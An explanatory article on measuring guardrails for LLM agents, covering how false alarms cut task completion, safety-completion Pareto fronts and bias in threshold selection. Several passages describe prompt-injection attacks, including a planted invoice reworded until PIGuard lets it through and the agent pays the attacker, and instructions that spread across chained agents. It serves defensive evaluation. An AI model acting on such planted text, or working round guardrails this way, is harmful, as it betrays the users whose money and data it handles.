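The sanitizer lowered task completion by 9 points and the detector lowered it by more than 41. We can't attribute the whole difference to the sanitizer's gentler response, because the sanitizer also receives the user's task and may be better at recognising attacks. The minimizer removes unnecessary information from tool-call arguments. Adding it to the sanitizer brought no measured benefit against these attacks and reduced completion by another 16 points, so losses can accumulate across guardrails as well as across steps.

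A second option is to block the call, return a reason and let the agent try again. In *GuardianAgentBench*, for example, the guardrail might tell the agent that a required user ID is missing. The agent can revise its plan and retry up to a set limit, after which the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a person. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the agent reads the feedback and either refuses or revises the action, and the guardrail checks the revision. With this option, the harm from a false alarm depends partly on how well the agent uses the feedback. *ToolSafe* (2026) found that feedback made agents' outputs more varied, and interpreted this as exploration that helps them find a safe way to finish.

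Retries also change the effective error rates. Suppose a guardrail wrongly blocks 10% of harmless calls and misses 10% of dangerous ones, and the agent gets four attempts at each action. If the attempts were independent, the guardrail would permanently block only 0.01% of harmless actions (0.1⁴), but an agent that kept attempting a dangerous action would succeed 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). Real attempts are not independent, since an identical call will usually get the same verdict, so both effects should be smaller. Retries still raise task completion partly by giving dangerous actions more chances to get through.

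Sankar and colleagues tested their guardrail, LEANGUARD, with and without feedback. A separate LLM judge flagged 6.5% of episodes with feedback, 5.6% without it and 9.7% with no guardrail. The difference between the two guardrail settings could be due to chance, and an audit of the episodes flagged with feedback found that some of the judge's objections were mistaken. LEANGUARD checks calls against exact rules, so rewording a forbidden call doesn't get it through. A classifier-based guardrail might do worse.

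Asking a person is a third outcome, besides blocking and allowing, and it needs its own rate. Suppose that of 100 harmless tasks, 70 finish without interruption, 20 finish after a person approves something, and 10 fail. The completion rate is 90% if the 20 count as completions and 70% if they count as failures. Safety results are ambiguous in the same way. If a guardrail blocks 60 of 100 attacks, misses 10 and refers 30 to a person, between 10 and 40 could get through, depending on how many the person approves. An evaluation that assumes the person is always right makes asking seem to have almost no downside, but someone who answers many unnecessary questions may start approving them without reading.

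A false alarm does the most harm when the guardrail responds by ending the run. The user loses the rest of the task and may have to clean up what the agent left half done, such as a trip with a flight booked and no hotel. Ending the run may still be the right response if there is strong evidence that an attacker has taken control of the agent.

### Measuring completion with the guardrail running

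The harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it, the task and the agent, so researchers can't use a classifier's error rates to work out how many tasks the agent will complete. They have to run the agent with the guardrail in place. *StepGuard* tests every guardrail with the same agent, tasks, tools and decoding settings, and replaces each blocked call with feedback, so only the guardrail changes.

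A guardrail can cause many tasks to fail even when the system removes only the sentences it flags. *AutoDojo* tested PIGuard this way with DeepSeek-v4-Pro. PIGuard stopped all of the benchmark's fixed attacks, but the number of banking, Slack and travel tasks the agent completed fell from 51 of 57 (89.5%) to 31 (54.4%).

The smaller DeepSeek-v4-Flash also completed 51 tasks without a guardrail, and its results by type of task are even more striking:

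| Tasks | Completed without a guardrail | Completed with PIGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 15 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Slack | 20 of 21 | 9 of 21 |
| Travel | 16 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

These are single runs, so the extra banking task means little, but the loss in travel is far too large to be noise. Testing only banking would suggest that PIGuard does not reduce utility, while testing only travel would suggest that it is unusable. According to *AutoDojo*, filters of this kind remove harmless content that the agent needs.

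Guardrails that restrict actions can vary just as much in their effect on task completion. Progent limits an agent to tool calls that fit a policy derived from the user's request. With GPT-4o-mini, it lowered completion from 66.7% to 63.2% on AgentDojo, but from 46.7% to 6.7% on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. Sankar and colleagues tested a deployment in which the agent could read data but not change it. Completion fell from 53.1% to 12.5% overall but stayed at about 75% in telecom, where tasks rarely require changing data.

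The 0% attack success rate also needs a caveat, because blocking an attack can make the user's task fail. In one banking example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill in which an attacker has planted instructions. PIGuard removes nearly all of the planted text, which stops the attack but leaves the agent with no bill to pay.

That attack used fixed wording. *AutoDojo* also has a language model rewrite the attack over six rounds, using only each version's success rate as feedback. In the bill example, the rewritten text looks like an ordinary invoice with an updated account number. PIGuard lets all of it through, and the agent pays the attacker. Across the 389 attack cases, rewriting raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 8.2% with DeepSeek-v4-Pro and to 28.0% with GPT-4o-mini. Without PIGuard, rewritten attacks on the GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 52.4% of the time, so PIGuard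 still helped. But its false alarms affect the user on every task, whether or not an attacker adapts.

### Comparing detectors at the same completion loss

If researchers can measure task completion with the guardrail running, they can also use it to set thresholds. They adjust the detectors until each one reduces completion by the same amount, rather than holding them all to the same false-alarm rate, and then compare attack success.

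Meta has published a comparison of this kind. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, describe the company's open-source guardrail system for agents, which combines the injection detector Prompt Guard 2 with a check on the agent's reasoning and a scanner for insecure code. The detector's model card, Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, compares six detectors on AgentDojo at a 3% reduction in utility:

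| Detector | Attacks prevented at a 3% loss of completion |
|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 81.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 78.4% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 67.6% |
| ProtectAI | 22.2% |
| Deepset | 13.5% |
| LLM Warden | 12.9% |

"Attacks prevented" appears to mean the relative fall in attack success. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a news summary of the LlamaFirewall paper, gives an attack success rate of 17.6% with no guardrail, 3.3% with Prompt Guard 2 and 13.7% with ProtectAI. Those are reductions of 81% and 22%, which match the model card. The starting rate matters because an 81% reduction from 17.6% removes about 14 successful attacks per 100 attempts, and the same reduction from 1% removes less than one.

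Comparing detectors at the same loss in task completion removes the advantage of running one's own detector at a stricter setting. Completion loss also reflects clustered errors, task length and the agent's ability to recover, which a per-output false-alarm rate leaves out. A detector whose false alarms rarely cause tasks to fail can use a lower threshold and catch more attacks for the same completion loss.

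The choice of 3% has the same problem as any fixed point, because the ranking could change at 1% or 10%. It is also unclear from the model card whether 3% means percentage points or a share of the tasks the agent would otherwise complete. Two detectors with the same loss can also cause different tasks to fail, and a failed calendar lookup has different consequences from a failed payment.

The result may not carry over to longer tasks either. If every false alarm made the task fail and errors were independent, a 3% loss over AgentDojo's average of 3.5 outputs would correspond to a false-alarm rate of about 0.9% per output. Keeping the loss at 3% over 50 outputs would require a rate of about 0.06%. A detector could perform well at 0.9% but poorly at 0.06%.

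Even on AgentDojo, *AutoDojo* got quite different results when it tested the 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 with five agent models. On average, the detector lowered the success rate of the fixed attack only from 27.8% to 24.2%, a reduction of 13% compared with Meta's 81%, and task completion hardly changed. The agents were different, and *AutoDojo* gave the detector one sentence at a time, which may have broken up the attack text. The threshold may also have been too high, since the detector could have flagged more text before completion fell by the 3% in Meta's test. Testing at that same 3% loss would have shown how much of the gap came from the threshold.

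## How is a Pareto front of safety and completion drawn and read?

Comparing detectors at the same completion loss, as Meta did, works when every guardrail has a threshold. But a team may be choosing among prompts, rule sets or models, each of which gives a single pair of safety and completion results. A Pareto front narrows these to the options worth considering.

### Finding the front

One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of settings that no other tested setting dominates.

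Suppose a team tries six prompts for an LLM judge on 100 attacks and 100 legitimate tasks:

| Prompt | Attacks stopped | Tasks completed | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 52 | Yes |
| 2 | 90 | 70 | Yes |
| 3 | 84 | 66 | No, 2 dominates it |
| 4 | 80 | 81 | Yes |
| 5 | 71 | 81 | No, 4 dominates it |
| 6 | 55 | 88 | Yes |

To find the front, we sort the settings by attacks stopped, highest first, and break ties by putting the setting with more completed tasks first. Then we go down the list and keep each setting that completes more tasks than every setting above it. With three or more measures, the simplest method is to compare every pair of settings.

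The front shows how much completion the team gives up for extra safety. Moving from prompt 6 to prompt 4 stops 25 more attacks and loses 7 tasks. Moving from 4 to 2 stops 10 more and loses 11, and moving from 2 to 1 stops 5 more and loses 18. Choosing among the four requires a base rate and a view of how bad each error is, as in the detection cost function.

Being on the front is only weak evidence that a guardrail is good. A guardrail that blocks everything is usually on it, because few others stop every attack. An agent with no guardrail is on it too, unless some guardrail stops attacks without reducing task completion. The front also slopes downward by construction, because any setting beaten on both measures is left off, so the slope alone is not evidence that safety and completion conflict.

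The settings are best plotted as separate points or joined with steps, because a straight line between prompts 4 and 2 suggests intermediate settings that can only be achieved by choosing between the two prompts at random.

### When to use a front instead of an ROC curve

An ROC curve suits a guardrail with a single threshold, where the catch rate and the false-alarm rate rise together. But rewriting a prompt, adding a rule or changing the model can improve both rates or make both worse. These changes produce a scatter of points, and the Pareto front separates the useful ones from the rest.

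Guardrails with several thresholds have the same problem. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that predicts how an agent's situation will change after each proposed action. It blocks the action if a score for immediate danger passes one threshold, and holds it if a combined score, which includes risk built up over earlier steps, passes another. Trying ten values of each threshold would give 100 pairs of error rates, many of them dominated.

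A front can also include a third measure, such as delay or running cost. These are results from Lin and colleagues on recorded AgentDojo runs:

| Guardrail | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamGuard | 76.9% | 29.4% | 0.03 |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | 76.6% | 19.6% | 1.18 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.45 |
| GuardAgent | 57.8% | 30.6% | 7.03 |
| PolicyGuard | 36.8% | 24.7% | 0.13 |
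| TRACES | 35.0% | 20.0% | 0.11 |
| SafePred | 33.5% | 5.1% | 8.01 |

On the two error rates alone, four of the seven guardrails are on the front: DreamGuard, AgentDoG-1.5, Llama Guard 4 and SafePred. DreamGuard is on it because it catches 0.3 points more than AgentDoG-1.5. But AgentDoG-1.5's false-alarm rate is almost ten points lower, so most users would prefer it if speed didn't matter. DreamGuard's main advantage is that it takes about a thirtieth of the time.

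Adding delay as a measure puts PolicyGuard and TRACES on the front as well, leaving only GuardAgent off it. With enough measures, nearly every guardrail is undominated, so a researcher could keep adding measures until their own method is on the front.

### Sweeping one guardrail through its settings

The points on a safety-completion plot can be different settings of the same guardrail, or different guardrails at a single setting each. The two kinds of plot look alike, but only the first shows how much completion a guardrail loses as it gets stricter.

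*Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) gives an example of the first kind. Sigdel and Baral built a permission layer that checks tool calls against five increasingly strict sets of rules, called policy packs. To test it, they replayed recorded sequences of tool calls without a language model. They turned 20% of the eligible calls into dangerous or invalid ones and added faults such as timeouts. Each pack had 45 runs.

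| Policy pack | Dangerous calls blocked | Runs completed | Calls made per call needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 0% | 16 of 45 (35.6%) | 3.77 |
| Format checks | 0% | 16 of 45 (35.6%) | 3.34 |
| Lists of allowed and forbidden tools | 0% | 16 of 45 (35.6%) | 3.34 |
| Limits on arguments, calls and cost | 59.7% | 6 of 45 (13.3%) | 1.69 |
| Approvals and redaction | 68.1% | 3 of 45 (6.7%) | 1.38 |

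The five packs give only three distinct combinations of prevention (the share of dangerous calls blocked) and completion. Adding limits on arguments, calls and cost raises prevention by 2.7 points for each point of completion lost. Adding approvals and redaction raises it by only 1.3 points for each point lost.

That last step is also uncertain. Sigdel and Baral report a p-value of 0.25 for both the gain in prevention and the loss of completion, so chance could explain either. The earlier drop from 16 completed runs to 6 has a p-value of 0.002.

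The size of the completion loss may not carry over to real agents, because they can sometimes look for another way to finish after a block, which a replayed script can't do.

Adding the number of calls as a third measure would remove the "no enforcement" pack from the front, because format checks do equally well on the other two measures with fewer calls. Runs under the strictest packs make far fewer calls, but this is not clearly a benefit. A run that a guardrail stops early makes few calls, and blocking everything would result in the fewest. Counting calls only in completed runs would avoid this problem.

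Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Safety Game*, sweep two methods on the same data. They study chatbot answers, not agent actions, but their comparison is a useful template. For each prompt, each method chooses among candidate answers scored for helpfulness and risk. A threshold filter discards every candidate above a set risk and picks the most helpful one left. Safety Game instead limits the average risk of a weighted mixture of candidates, so it can include a borderline answer if the others are safe enough.

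The test used 440 unsafe requests, each with 16 candidate answers that people had labelled as safe refusals or unsafe help. Every method used the same risk scores from Llama Guard 3, and an LLM judge rated how informative the safe refusals were. A lower risk budget makes Safety Game stricter.

| Method and setting | Expected rate of unsafe answers | Requests with a safe answer | Refusal quality (1 to 3) |
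|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Game, budget −10 | 0.9% | 436 | 1.98 |
| Safety Game, budget −5 | 1.1% | 436 | 2.01 |
| Safety Game, budget −2 | 15.5% | 419 | 2.11 |
| Safety Game, budget −1 | 27.2% | 365 | 2.06 |
| Safety Game, budget 0 | 39.7% | 262 | 1.95 |
| Threshold filter, 0.5 | 18.0% | 284 | 2.02 |
| Always the lowest-risk answer | 15.7% | 436 | 1.99 |

In Nguyen and Tran-Thanh's budget sweep, safety and coverage (the number of requests with a safe answer) both improve as the budget gets stricter. The tradeoff is therefore with refusal quality, although they describe the sweep as a Pareto front between safety and coverage. On all three measures, the budgets of −10, −5 and −2 are on Safety Game's own front. Going from −5 to −2 raises refusal quality by only 0.1 but raises the rate of unsafe answers from 1.1% to 15.5%.

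The main comparison uses a budget of −2. Safety Game does not dominate the rule that always picks the lowest-risk answer there, because that rule gives a safe answer to 17 more requests. Safety Game does dominate it at a budget of −5, so the sweep is stronger evidence for Safety Game than the single setting the paper emphasises.

The filter's sweep is harder to interpret. At its strictest threshold, 0.1, the filter gave safe answers to 338 requests according to the text but 392 according to the table, so Safety Game's lead over it at a budget of −2 is either 81 requests or 27.

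Because all 440 requests were unsafe, the sweep also doesn't measure anything equivalent to completion. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh tested 100 ordinary and borderline requests, but only with a budget of −2, so we don't know how much the stricter budgets would reduce helpfulness on harmless requests.

### One point per guardrail

DreamGuard's main plot is the second kind. Lin and colleagues ran a GPT-5.1 agent on 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases, and each guardrail checked the agent's tool calls before they ran.

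| Guardrail | Unsafe cases kept safe | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 9 of 48 (18.8%) | 49 of 52 (94.2%) |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | 15 of 48 (31.3%) | 47 of 52 (90.4%) |
| SafePred | 20 of 48 (41.7%) | 35 of 52 (67.3%) |
| GuardAgent | 24 of 48 (50.0%) | 40 of 52 (76.9%) |
| PolicyGuard | 24 of 48 (50.0%) | 42 of 52 (80.8%) |
| TRACES | 27 of 48 (56.3%) | 47 of 52 (90.4%) |
| TS-Guard | 32 of 48 (66.7%) | 47 of 52 (90.4%) |
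| DreamGuard | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 47 of 52 (90.4%) |

Only DreamGuard and "no defence" are undominated. Lin and colleagues conclude that DreamGuard lies beyond the safety-utility frontier of existing guardrails. But that frontier has one point per guardrail, so it can't show what TS-Guard or TRACES would achieve at a stricter setting.

DreamGuard also has just one point. Lin and colleagues report this test only at a target false-alert level of 0.6, which means DreamGuard is meant to flag 60% of safe calibration runs. A lower target might have preserved more completed tasks, and a higher one might have stopped more attacks.

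DreamGuard, TS-Guard, TRACES and AgentDoG-1.5 all happened to complete 47 tasks, which makes this comparison fairer than most of its kind. Still, a stricter TS-Guard might have caught three more unsafe cases without completing fewer tasks, matching DreamGuard.

The lead over TS-Guard is also small for a test of this size. The 95% interval is 59% to 83% for DreamGuard and 53% to 78% for TS-Guard. These intervals treat the two results as separate samples, but both guardrails were tested on the same cases, so a paired test is more appropriate. The three-case lead would be the strongest evidence for DreamGuard if it also kept safe every case that TS-Guard did. Even then, an exact two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.25.

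Lin and colleagues report a p-value below 0.05 for their paired test. Pooling their three runs of the experiment could produce a lower value, but the runs appear to reuse the same cases, so they aren't three independent samples. DreamGuard may well be better than TS-Guard, but 48 unsafe cases are too few to establish it.

### Reducing a front to one number

The most common summary of a front is its hypervolume. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) defines this as the size of the region that the front dominates, measured from a reference point. With two measures, the hypervolume is an area. To find it, we draw a rectangle from the reference point to each setting and measure the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once.

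If one front dominates another, it has the larger hypervolume, as long as the reference point is worse than every point on both fronts in both safety and completion. A larger hypervolume doesn't prove dominance, because when two fronts cross, the choice of reference point can determine which has the larger hypervolume.

The invented guardrails A and B illustrate this, with the share of harmless actions allowed (1 minus the false-alarm rate) in place of completion.

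| Reference point | Hypervolume of A | Hypervolume of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% caught, 0% allowed | 0.824 | 0.914 |
| 50% caught, 80% allowed | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| 0% caught, 90% allowed | 0.064 | 0.048 |

B wins clearly with the first reference point and narrowly with the next, and A wins with the last. A reference point of 90% allowed gives no credit for settings with a false-alarm rate of 10% or more, including those where B does better than A. That reference point would be reasonable for a user who can't tolerate so many false alarms, but a researcher could also choose it to make A win.

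Ishibuchi (2022) found that changing the reference point changed the results of comparisons between optimisation methods, and recommended reporting several summary measures. According to *How to Specify a Reference Point in Hypervolume Calculation* (Ishibuchi, Imada and colleagues), researchers usually choose a point slightly worse than the nadir, which combines the worst value of each measure on the front. For A and B together, the nadir is the table's middle row. That rule limits the researcher's choice, but the nadir depends on which settings are compared. Adding a setting that blocks everything would move the nadir to 0% allowed.

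The highest completion at a required level of safety is an easier summary to understand than a hypervolume. If a guardrail must catch at least 60% of dangerous actions, A allows 99% of harmless ones and B allows 95%. If it must catch at least 85%, A allows 80% and B allows 90%. The choice of requirement can therefore favour one guardrail, as can the choice of a fixed false-alarm rate.

A minimum safety requirement can also exaggerate small differences when there are few settings. Among Sigdel and Baral's packs, the one that limits arguments, calls and cost meets a requirement to block 59% of dangerous calls, and it completes 13.3% of runs. If the requirement rises to 60%, only the strictest pack meets it, and that pack completes 6.7% of runs.

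### Why a front of noisy settings looks too good

The front consists of the settings with the best test results. Some of those results are partly due to luck, so the front usually looks better than it really is. The effect grows with the number of settings tried.

Suppose a team tests 48 equally good settings, each on a different set of 50 attacks, and the true attack success rate is 46% for every setting. The lowest measured rate would typically be about 30%. If the team also measures completion, and its errors are independent of those in the attack results, about four or five settings will be undominated on average. These will form a downward-sloping front even though there is no tradeoff.

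Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, tested 48 guardrail settings on a chatbot, covering every combination of four optional safety instructions and three filter modes. The first mode had no filter, the second replaced responses that scored at least 0.5 for harmfulness, and the third replaced those that scored at least 0.8. The paper labels the 0.8 filter "strict", but it is more lenient than the 0.5 filter. Abdulkadir tested each setting on 50 requests for malware, 50 jailbreak prompts and 50 harmless prompts.

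The published table lists 47 of the settings. On the malware and harmless results, three of them are undominated:

| Safety instructions, all with the 0.5 filter | Malware requests that succeeded | Harmless prompts with a response flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Both jailbreak instructions | 19 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| One jailbreak and one malware instruction | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Both jailbreak instructions and one malware instruction | 21 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

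The three differ by only one malware request each, and the same table contains larger random differences. Without safety instructions, 22 malware requests succeeded with the 0.5 filter and 19 with the 0.8 filter. If the chatbot had given the same responses both times, the 0.8 filter could not have stopped more requests, because it replaces fewer responses. Random variation in the responses probably accounts for the difference.

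Averages over many settings are more reliable than the front. Across all 16 combinations of instructions, adding the 0.5 filter lowered the malware success rate from about 50% to 44%. But the same classifier did both the filtering and the judging. About 90% of jailbreaks still counted as successful with the 0.5 filter. If the judge also used a cutoff of 0.5, these must have been standard refusals that the classifier scored as harmful, perhaps because of the wording of the prompts. The harmless-prompt measure doesn't count useful answers, so it doesn't measure completion.

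Choosing the front on one set of data and measuring the chosen settings again on new data corrects for selection. In *Mind the Gap*, Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) did this with settings for a model that classifies loan applicants, measuring precision and catch rate. They calculated two hypervolumes on the new data, one for the chosen settings that performed best and one for those that performed worst.

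| Settings tried | Hypervolume when chosen | On new data, best of the chosen settings | On new data, worst of the chosen settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.583 | 0.565 |
| 100 | 0.636 | 0.613 | 0.597 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.627 | 0.606 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.572 |

Trying 500 settings instead of 200 made the original front look better. On the new data, the best of the chosen settings also improved, but the worst got considerably worse. A user who picked a setting from the original front could have picked one of the worst.

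More noise can increase the loss. In simulations for *Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* (2011), searches with high noise produced fronts that looked reasonable but did not reappear when the chosen settings were measured again.

A researcher should fix the list of chosen settings first and then report each one's result on the new data, including those that are now dominated. Feurer and colleagues explain that measuring every setting on the new data and drawing a new front from those results brings the problem back, because the settings are then selected using the new data. Dropping only the chosen settings that did badly on the new data is also too generous, since a user relying on the original results might have picked one of them.

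Feurer and colleagues also suggest treating one method as better than another only if the hypervolume of its worst chosen settings exceeds that of the other's best. By this rule, the model in the table beat a simpler one after 200 settings, but the comparison was inconclusive after 500.

Abdulkadir partly applied this remedy in a separate automated search. The search tried 24 settings on 10 prompts of each type, and Abdulkadir then tested the best five on all 50. The larger test was worthwhile because, with only 10 prompts, one lucky response changes a rate by ten percentage points. But the 50 prompts probably included the original 10, in which case a fifth of the final score came from the data used to select the settings.

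## How should a threshold be chosen and its uncertainty stated?

A guardrail whose threshold was picked because it did best on the test data will usually do worse on new data, for the same reason that a Pareto front of noisy settings looks too good. Choosing the threshold on separate data removes this bias. But the error rates are still uncertain if the sample is small, and the data in deployment may differ from the data used to choose the threshold.

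### Why the best threshold looks too good

Suppose a guardrail gives every action a random score. It can't tell dangerous actions from harmless ones, so its catch rate and false-alarm rate are equal on average at any threshold. A researcher tests it on two dangerous actions (D) and two harmless ones (H), and picks the threshold with the largest gap between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. The four actions can come in six equally likely orders, from highest score to lowest:

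| Order | What the best threshold flags | Catch rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| D D H H | The first two | 100 points |
| D H D H | The first one | 50 points |
| D H H D | The first one | 50 points |
| H D D H | The first three | 50 points |
| H D H D | Nothing | 0 points |
| H H D D | Nothing | 0 points |

The gap averages about 42 percentage points, even though the guardrail is worthless. On new actions, the gap at the chosen threshold would average zero.

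A larger test set shrinks the bias. With *n* dangerous and *n* harmless actions, the average gap for a random guardrail is:

(4ⁿ ÷ C − 1) ÷ 2*n*

Here C is the number of ways to choose *n* items from 2*n*. The formula gives 23 points for 10 actions of each kind, 8 points for 100 and 3 points for 1,000.

The same bias is smaller in guardrails that work. Suppose the scores of dangerous and harmless actions follow bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart. The best threshold then has a true catch rate of 84% and a true false-alarm rate of 16%. A researcher who chooses a threshold using 20 dangerous and 20 harmless actions will typically measure about 90% and 10% on those actions. With 100 of each, the figures are about 86% and 14%.

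### How medical researchers handle cutoffs

Researchers have measured the same problem in medical tests, using data from real patients. The PHQ-9 is a nine-question depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, and a clinic follows up anyone who scores at or above a cutoff. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) pooled 44,503 participants from 100 studies, about 10% of whom had major depression. In the pooled data, a cutoff of 8 had the largest gap between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate.

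The researchers then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes and looked for the best cutoff in each sample. With 100 participants, the best cutoff ranged from 2 to 21, and only 17% of samples gave the correct answer of 8. With 1,000 participants, it ranged from 5 to 11. The samples also overstated how many depressed people the questionnaire catches:

| Participants per sample | Error in catch rate, best cutoff in each sample | Error in catch rate, cutoff fixed at 8 |
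|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.4 points | −0.8 points |
| 200 | +4.9 points | +0.2 points |
| 500 | +2.2 points | +0.1 points |
| 1,000 | +1.8 points | −0.1 points |

Fixing the cutoff in advance removed nearly all of the bias. The false-alarm rate was accurate to within a percentage point throughout, probably because a sample of 100 has about 90 people without depression and only 10 with it. A guardrail test with few dangerous actions would have the same problem with its catch rate.

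Every sample came from the same population, so the best cutoff differed between samples only by chance. Levis and colleagues note that many researchers have taken such differences as evidence that their own patients need a different cutoff. The median study in the pooled data had just 194 participants.

Another bias arises when researchers publish results only for the cutoffs that did well. According to *The diagnostic accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-2 (PHQ-2)*, a 2012 meta-analysis of the PHQ-9 found that the catch rate improved as the cutoff rose. This is impossible with complete data, because a stricter cutoff can't catch more of the same people. It can happen when studies report different cutoffs. A study whose depressed patients happened to score high will find a high cutoff best and report that one, so the pooled result for high cutoffs comes mostly from such studies.

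In *Selective cutoff reporting in studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, Levis, Benedetti and colleagues compared meta-analyses of published results with meta-analyses of individual patients' data. They found that selective reporting makes the catch rate look too low below the standard cutoff and too high above it. The remedy is to publish results at every cutoff. A survey of guardrails that collected results only at each paper's chosen threshold could be biased in the same way.

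Medicine also has a reporting rule for this in STARD, the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy (EQUATOR Network, *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles*). Under item 12, papers should define each cutoff and give the reason for it, "distinguishing pre-specified from exploratory" (*completed STARD checklist*). STARD doesn't forbid exploratory cutoffs, but readers can discount them if they know which ones they are. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) extends STARD with a minimum set of reporting criteria for AI studies. It has 40 items, of which 14 are new and four revised, according to the checklist for a study called *AUDIT-AI*.

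### Choosing the threshold on other data

The same discipline works for guardrails:

1. Write down the rule for choosing the threshold before seeing any results. It might be the highest catch rate with at most 1% of harmless actions flagged, or the lowest expected cost at a stated β.
2. Apply the rule to calibration data that shares no tasks, templates or attack wordings with the test data.
3. Freeze the threshold, together with the prompt, the model version and anything else that affects the scores.
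4. Run the test once and report the error rates it gives, even if the false-alarm rate misses its target.
5. Do the same for every baseline, with the same calibration data and a similar amount of tuning.

A team that finds a bug after the test can fix it and run the test again, but it should tell readers. If data are scarce, the team can use cross-validation, choosing the threshold on four fifths of the tasks, testing it on the remaining fifth, and rotating until every task has been used for testing. Each rotation may produce a different threshold, so this measures how well the rule for choosing a threshold works, not how well any one threshold does. For a judge that doesn't output scores, the team can try several prompts on the calibration data and freeze the best one.

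*SAFETY SENTRY* lets readers compare a threshold chosen from the test data with one chosen beforehand. Its guardrail first checks whether "refuse" is the most probable verdict. If not, it executes the action when the probability of "execute", as a share of the combined probability of "execute" and "ask", reaches the threshold. The paper measures an over-ask rate (how often the guardrail asks about actions it should simply execute) and an under-ask rate (how often it executes actions it should ask about).

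The paper tries every threshold on its 1,436 test actions and names three. The "autonomous" threshold keeps the over-ask rate to about 5%, the "conservative" threshold keeps the under-ask rate to about 5%, and the "balanced" threshold, 0.68, has the lowest sum of the two rates. The main results use the balanced threshold. In an appendix, the researchers set aside part of the training data, used it to choose a threshold of 0.65 by the same criterion, and tested that threshold once without changing it.

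| | Threshold from test data (0.68) | Threshold from development data (0.65) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| Over-ask rate | 5.05% | 4.63% |
| Under-ask rate | 4.96% | 5.12% |
| Over-ask rate, unseen email service | 16.5% | 14.0% |
| Under-ask rate, unseen email service | 7.7% | 9.7% |

The two columns are nearly the same, so test-set selection doesn't explain the good results. This is plausible because the researchers tuned only one number and had about 1,000 actions on which it mattered. The check is slightly imperfect because the appendix probably used a retrained model. If both columns described the same trained model, the original sweep should have found the threshold of 0.65, which has the lower sum of error rates on the test data (9.75 against 10.01 points).

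Each baseline, by contrast, has one fixed operating point because, according to the paper, commercial APIs don't reveal the probabilities needed for a threshold sweep. But several baselines are open-weight models, such as Llama and Qwen, whose probabilities researchers can read. Sweeping those would show how much of the lead over them depends on the threshold.

The paper also reports a different balanced threshold for each of three services: 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a ticketing system. The paper's interpretation is that riskier services call for more caution. But the test set has only 688 actions across eight services, an average of 86 each. Given how much the best PHQ-9 cutoff varied in samples of 100, chance could account for a good part of the difference.

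Tuning the baseline can reverse a result. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) studied Jev, a model that answers a developer's yes-or-no question with a probability. They asked it whether a text is harmful and used it to screen chat prompts, not agent actions. One policy blocks every prompt that scores at least 0.5. A tiered policy blocks prompts that score at least 0.9 and admits those below 0.3. For the rest, it lets the chatbot answer and then has Jev check the answer.

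| Policy | Harmful prompts answered (of 720) | Harmless prompts refused (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold, 0.5 | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Tiered, original thresholds | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Single threshold, retuned to 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Tiered, retuned | 3.9% | 4.0% |

The first two rows can't be ranked without weighing the two errors. When retuned to the same refusal rate, the single threshold beats the original tiered policy. The retuned tiered policy then answers about five fewer harmful prompts, but it had three thresholds fitted to the test data, while the simpler policy had one. Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tuned both policies on 60% of the prompts, with a 10% cap on refusals, and tested them on the other 40%. The advantage disappeared there, with both policies answering 2.8% of harmful prompts and refusing 14% of harmless ones. The tuned tiered policy also no longer reviewed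 any answers. This was a single split, so the review step may still have a small benefit.

### When the data change

The procedure protects against luck in the test sample, but it can't protect against a change in the kind of data. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* shows how large the effect of such a change can be. The paper tests DonkeyRail, a guardrail that flags an agent's reply when it closely resembles the emails the agent has retrieved. DonkeyRail is meant to stop planted instructions that spread by getting agents to copy them. In the experiment, a reply counts as dangerous if it leads the next two agents in a chain to carry out the planted instruction.

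The researcher decided before collecting data to set the threshold just above the fourth-highest score among 192 legitimate replies, so that at most three of them would raise an alarm. None did, which means the top four scores were tied. If the test replies had come from the same source, this rule would have produced at most about four false alarms in another 192.

But the test used new request templates and new formats for the emails. The guardrail raised 15 false alarms on replies by GPT-6 Luna and 69, or 36%, on replies by GPT-6.1 Sol. It also caught only one of Luna's 19 dangerous replies, compared with 11 at the default threshold of 0.5. In an earlier round, the calibration and test replies had shared templates, and the guardrail raised no false alarms on the test replies. A random split of one data set would therefore have hidden the problem, so the calibration and test data should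 differ in templates and sources as well as in individual items.

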